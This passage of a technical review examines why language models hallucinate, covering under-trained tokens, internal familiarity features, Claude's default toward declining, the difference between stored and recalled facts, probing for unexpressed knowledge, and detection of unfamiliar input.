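They then checked the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with repetitive prompts that lead a model to output an ordinary token with high probability. They confirmed a token as undertrained if its probability stayed below 1%.

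| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens checked | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 993 | 14 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 462 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 151,646 | 2,968 | 2,047 |

The comparison between GPT-NeoX and OLMo is the most informative because they use the same tokeniser. Its developers built it on GPT-NeoX's training corpus, and GPT-NeoX has only ten confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo, which trained on different text, has 178. Some of the other models' counts include spare tokens that developers left unused on purpose. OLMo's training text is public, so Land and Bartolo could also compare their rankings with how often each token appeared in it, and the two agreed closely from the rarest tokens to the most common.

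These tokens are the smallest possible gaps in training, and they can cause hallucinated or garbled output. They are probably a minor cause of everyday false answers, though, because users rarely type strings like "TheNitrome". An obscure surname is different because the tokeniser usually splits it into common fragments. The model has trained on each fragment many times, but rarely or never on the combination.

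### Names with no stored attributes

Ferrando and colleagues looked for signs of such unfamiliar combinations inside the network. They asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. For each unit of a sparse autoencoder, they calculated

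$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

where each $f$ is the share of names in that group that activate the unit. Some units responded almost only to known entities and others almost only to unknown ones. The most general ones, which worked for all four types of entity, were in the middle layers.

One unit was active for "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another for "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". A reader would still recognize the misspelled player, but the network responds to the misspelling similarly to how it responds to an unfamiliar name.

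These labels depend on whether the model answered correctly, so a unit might have responded to something other than familiarity, such as how easy an attribute is to guess. Ferrando and colleagues therefore also tested the units on 283 titles of songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff. As expected, the "unknown" units were more active on these titles and the "known" units were less active.

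Interventions give stronger evidence, since autoencoder units can look meaningful without affecting the output. The researchers asked Gemma 2 2B's chat version 100 questions about unknown entities while adding a multiple of a unit's direction to its activations. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the model decline nearly every question, while strengthening the "known" direction made it decline slightly less often than it did without intervention. In one example of the latter, the model invented details about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss without the intervention.

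The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations themselves, so their effect could have come from general disruption. The researchers therefore also tested the reverse, changing the weights so that no part of the network could write in the "unknown" direction. The model then declined to answer much less often. General disruption is less likely to explain this result, because the change removes a signal instead of adding a large one. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

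The "unknown" direction also affects the third step. Strengthening this direction reduced the later heads' attention to the name, even for well-known entities. A model that treats a name as unfamiliar may therefore fail to retrieve facts it has stored.

Ferrando and colleagues found these directions using autoencoders trained on the base model, yet the directions also affected how often the chat model declined to answer. Next-token training seems to produce a familiarity signal that post-training connects to declining. This fits Kang and colleagues' fine-tuning results on abstention.

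### A default towards declining

Anthropic studied the same behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025). The paper uses attribution graphs, diagrams that estimate how much each active feature contributed to a particular output token.

When the researchers prompted the model as a base model with "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with pickleball. In its usual role as an assistant, it replied that it couldn't find a record of a sports figure with that name. In the graph for this reply, features related to sport raised the probability of naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them.

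The "can't answer" features seem to be active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be active by default for any name, strengthen them. When the prompt is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress both the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features, which allows the model to answer "Basketball".

To test this, the researchers strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin question, and the model named seemingly random sports, including chess. When they weakened the same features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

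Some tests did not fit this account. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the Jordan question, whereas the "unknown" direction in Gemma 2 2B could produce such a refusal. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they have identified only part of the mechanism, which seems right. The graphs cover only a handful of prompts, so they can't show how often this process determines whether Claude declines.

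### When a familiar name leads to an invented answer

If known-entity features suppress the default, whether the model answers depends partly on whether the name is familiar. But a familiar name doesn't guarantee that the model can retrieve the requested fact. In simplified form, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Model can retrieve the fact | Model cannot retrieve the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar name | Correct answer | Invented answer |
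| Unfamiliar name | Unnecessary refusal | Appropriate refusal |

The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It responded with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it responded that it had no reliable information.

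In the Karpathy case, several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model declined to answer. The model's familiarity with Karpathy's name therefore helped produce the false answer. Once the model starts to answer, it is likely to name a famous paper on the right subject.

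The experiment shows why Claude answered, but not whether a correct answer was missing from its training text. Karpathy has written widely cited papers, and a web corpus surely names some of them, so Claude may have stored one and failed to retrieve it.

The same mechanism could explain false answers about facts missing from the training data. A question about a celebrity's childhood address combines a very familiar name with a detail the corpus may not contain. If post-training teaches a model to decline only questions about obscure people, the model may still invent the address. To prevent this, developers would need to include post-training questions about famous people that the model can't answer.

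### Facts never stored and facts not recalled

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often a wrong answer concerns a fact that the model has in fact stored. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each question got eight responses, and its grade was

$$g(q) = \frac{\text{correct responses}}{\text{correct responses} + \text{incorrect responses}}$$

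To test storage, they showed the model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and asked it to continue the passage or to answer a question about the next fact. A fact counted as stored if the grade was above one half on at least one of these two tasks. It counted as known if the grade was above one half on all four ordinary questions given without the passage. Two of these questions named the first entity and required the second, and the other two named the second and required the first.

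For example, a model might complete a passage about where Oasis played their first gig but fail to name the band that first played at the Boardwalk club. Calderon and colleagues would call this a recall failure. If the model couldn't complete the passage either, they would call it an encoding failure, meaning that the model had not stored the fact.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% without reasoning first and 11–12% with reasoning. For GPT-5.2, more than 70% of all failures involved facts the model had stored but failed to recall, rather than facts it had not stored. This share was larger for stronger models.

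Smaller models had stored far fewer facts. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the one with 1 billion parameters had not stored 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the one with 27 billion. Nearly every large corpus contains Wikipedia, so many of the facts that the smallest model lacked were probably in its training text. An encoding failure therefore does not always mean that the fact was missing from the corpus.

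The two definitions exaggerate the contrast, because a fact needs only one success to count as stored but four to count as known. Suppose a model has a 92% chance of passing each task, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of two tasks 99% of the time but all four only 72% of the time, which is close to the published pattern, even though no task is harder than another. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so the definitions explain less of the gap than this example suggests. GPT-5 also recalled only 82.9% of stored facts when the questions followed the original direction, so not all of its failures come from requiring both directions.

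The passage may also help a model infer an answer it never stored. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that should be hard to guess from the passage and did not let the models reason on this test, but some lucky or informed guesses probably remain, which would make storage look more complete than it is.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

A subject's popularity affects whether a model can recall a fact much more than whether the model has stored it. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results for facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

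| | Most viewed | Least viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% |

Multiplying the first two rows shows that the model stored and directly recalled about 84% of the popular facts and 60% of the rare ones. If it had stored rare facts as often as popular ones but recalled them no better, the rare-fact figure would rise only to 63%. About 3 points of the 24-point gap therefore come from storage and the other 21 from recall.

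This changes how to interpret the correlations between rarity and error that Kandpal and Mallen found. Their explanation, that models have not learned rare facts, is probably still right for the older and smaller models they tested. In the strongest recent models, at least for facts on Wikipedia, the more common problem is failure to recall facts the model has learned.

In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a later summary of the work, Calderon and Yona (2026) suggest that further gains may come less from larger models or more data. The suggestion about data doesn't quite follow, because the training text also affects recall. When each person had only one biography, Allen-Zhu and Li's models could complete it but rarely answer questions about it. Varying the biographies largely solved the problem. The test with the Wikipedia passage would count such facts as stored even without the varied biographies.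 Some recall failures may likewise come from facts that appeared too rarely or in too few forms.

Wikipedia facts are also among the best covered in training data, so the 95–98% figure doesn't show how many private people's birthdays a model has stored.

Questions in the reverse direction were harder for nearly all the models. GPT-5 recalled 74% of stored facts in reverse. But when the question listed four possible answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a problem of recall.

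Multiple choice can't establish this, because the options include the name that the model would otherwise have to produce. If Oasis is one of the options, a model can select it by using its ordinary link from Oasis to the Boardwalk, without a link from the club to the band. Wikipedia's facts may also appear in the opposite order elsewhere in the corpus, unlike the invented facts that Berglund and colleagues used. The results therefore don't contradict their finding about facts that appear in only one direction in the training data.

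### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Researchers can also look for unexpressed knowledge inside the network. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 facts that are hard to guess, such as people's spouses and the authors of books. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. They then measured knowledge by how well a scoring method ranks correct answers above wrong ones:

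$$K = \frac{\text{pairs with the correct answer ranked higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer}}$$

With two correct wordings and three wrong answers, there are six pairs. If the method ranks five of them correctly, $K$ is 0.83.

The researchers compared scores based on the model's output probabilities with those of a linear classifier, which they had trained on other questions to predict from internal activations whether an answer was correct. On average, the classifier's $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 but only 14% for Llama 3, so the amount of unexpressed knowledge varies greatly between models.

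For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Sampling more answers is therefore not a reliable way to recover such facts. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest internal score improved accuracy by 12% relative to the model's most probable answer. Accuracy could have improved by a further 40% if the model had produced the correct answers that the classifier would have ranked first.

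### How written reasoning can help or mislead

Reasoning helps models recall facts even when a question needs no deduction. In the Wikipedia study, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that models designed for reasoning had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. If reasoning mainly helped models guess or deduce answers, the difference should have been smaller. However, a model that lacks one fact may also lack the related facts it would need to deduce it.

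*Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026) describes two ways that generating more tokens before answering can help a model. The extra tokens give the network more computation, whatever their content. The model may also write down related facts, which make the right answer more likely to come next. For the Boardwalk, for instance, it might first write about Manchester and bands of the early 1990s.

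*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on trivia questions with and without an instruction to think step by step. It concludes that the models don't do their best reasoning for recall by default, and that reinforcement learning can improve this reasoning.

The related facts can be false. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that a hallucinated final answer is more likely when the reasoning contains hallucinated facts. Difficult questions could produce both kinds of error, so this correlation alone wouldn't prove that one causes the other. But the researchers also improved accuracy by generating several attempts at each question and favouring those whose reasoning made only true factual statements. Difficulty is a less complete explanation of this result, because all the attempts being compared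 answered the same question.

### A wrong token and the text that follows

The last step, picking a token, can cause an error even when retrieval has worked. In the invented birthday example near the start, the model gives the correct month, March, a probability of 96.2%. A random draw from the full distribution therefore produces something else 3.8% of the time, nearly always a wrong month. If the program always picks the most probable token, it gives March every time.

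For the woman whose birthday the corpus never mentions, the model gives the three months equal probability. Removing the randomness makes the model give the same month each time, but that month is no more likely to be right. Less random decoding can therefore prevent errors on facts the model has retrieved, but it can't supply missing ones.

Ji and colleagues cite evidence that top-$k$ sampling, which draws at random from the $k$ most probable tokens, is associated with more hallucination in dialogue systems. But random draws can't explain most of the recall failures in the Wikipedia study. That study counted a fact as failed only if at least half of the gradable responses to at least one question were wrong, so an occasional unlucky draw would not have been enough.

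Once a wrong token is in the text, the model bases its later predictions partly on it. After Claude 3.5 Haiku said that Michael Batkin played pickleball, it added that pickleball is a paddle sport combining elements of tennis, badminton and table tennis. This description is accurate, and it makes the invented claim about Batkin look better informed.

### Can internal states reveal unfamiliar input?

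A system could avoid some of these errors if it detected unfamiliar input before answering, for example by measuring how far the vectors for a new input lie from those for the training inputs. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, developed a detector for summarisation and translation systems. They argue that unfamiliar input may be especially harmful when a model writes text, because it makes many predictions in a row and each depends on the last. Their method let a system output its better summaries and translations and withhold the worse ones.

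A detector that withheld answers only for unfamiliar input would miss some errors and might block correct answers. A question about a recently replaced company head looks familiar, so the detector would let the outdated stored answer through. It would also miss the error on the Karpathy question, which would pass a check for unfamiliar names. It might block the correct answer to a new twelve-digit sum because the sum is unfamiliar.

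Ferrando and colleagues therefore also looked for signs that an answer would be wrong. They examined an earlier Google model, Gemma 2B, just before it began to answer, excluding questions it declined. One autoencoder unit was more active before wrong answers than before correct ones, and its activity distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.73. The same unit is active on news text about undisclosed or undetermined facts, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation.

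This result is evidence that a warning signal exists, but the unit separates wrong answers from correct ones too poorly to be a reliable filter. The test also used the same kinds of entity and question as the search for the unit, so it doesn't show how well the signal would work for legal advice, long answers or another language.

The model's statements can be less informative than its internal state. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, it favoured "yes" even for unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" direction for well-known names made "yes" less likely, so the signal influences the reply. But it was too weak to overcome the model's general tendency to say yes.
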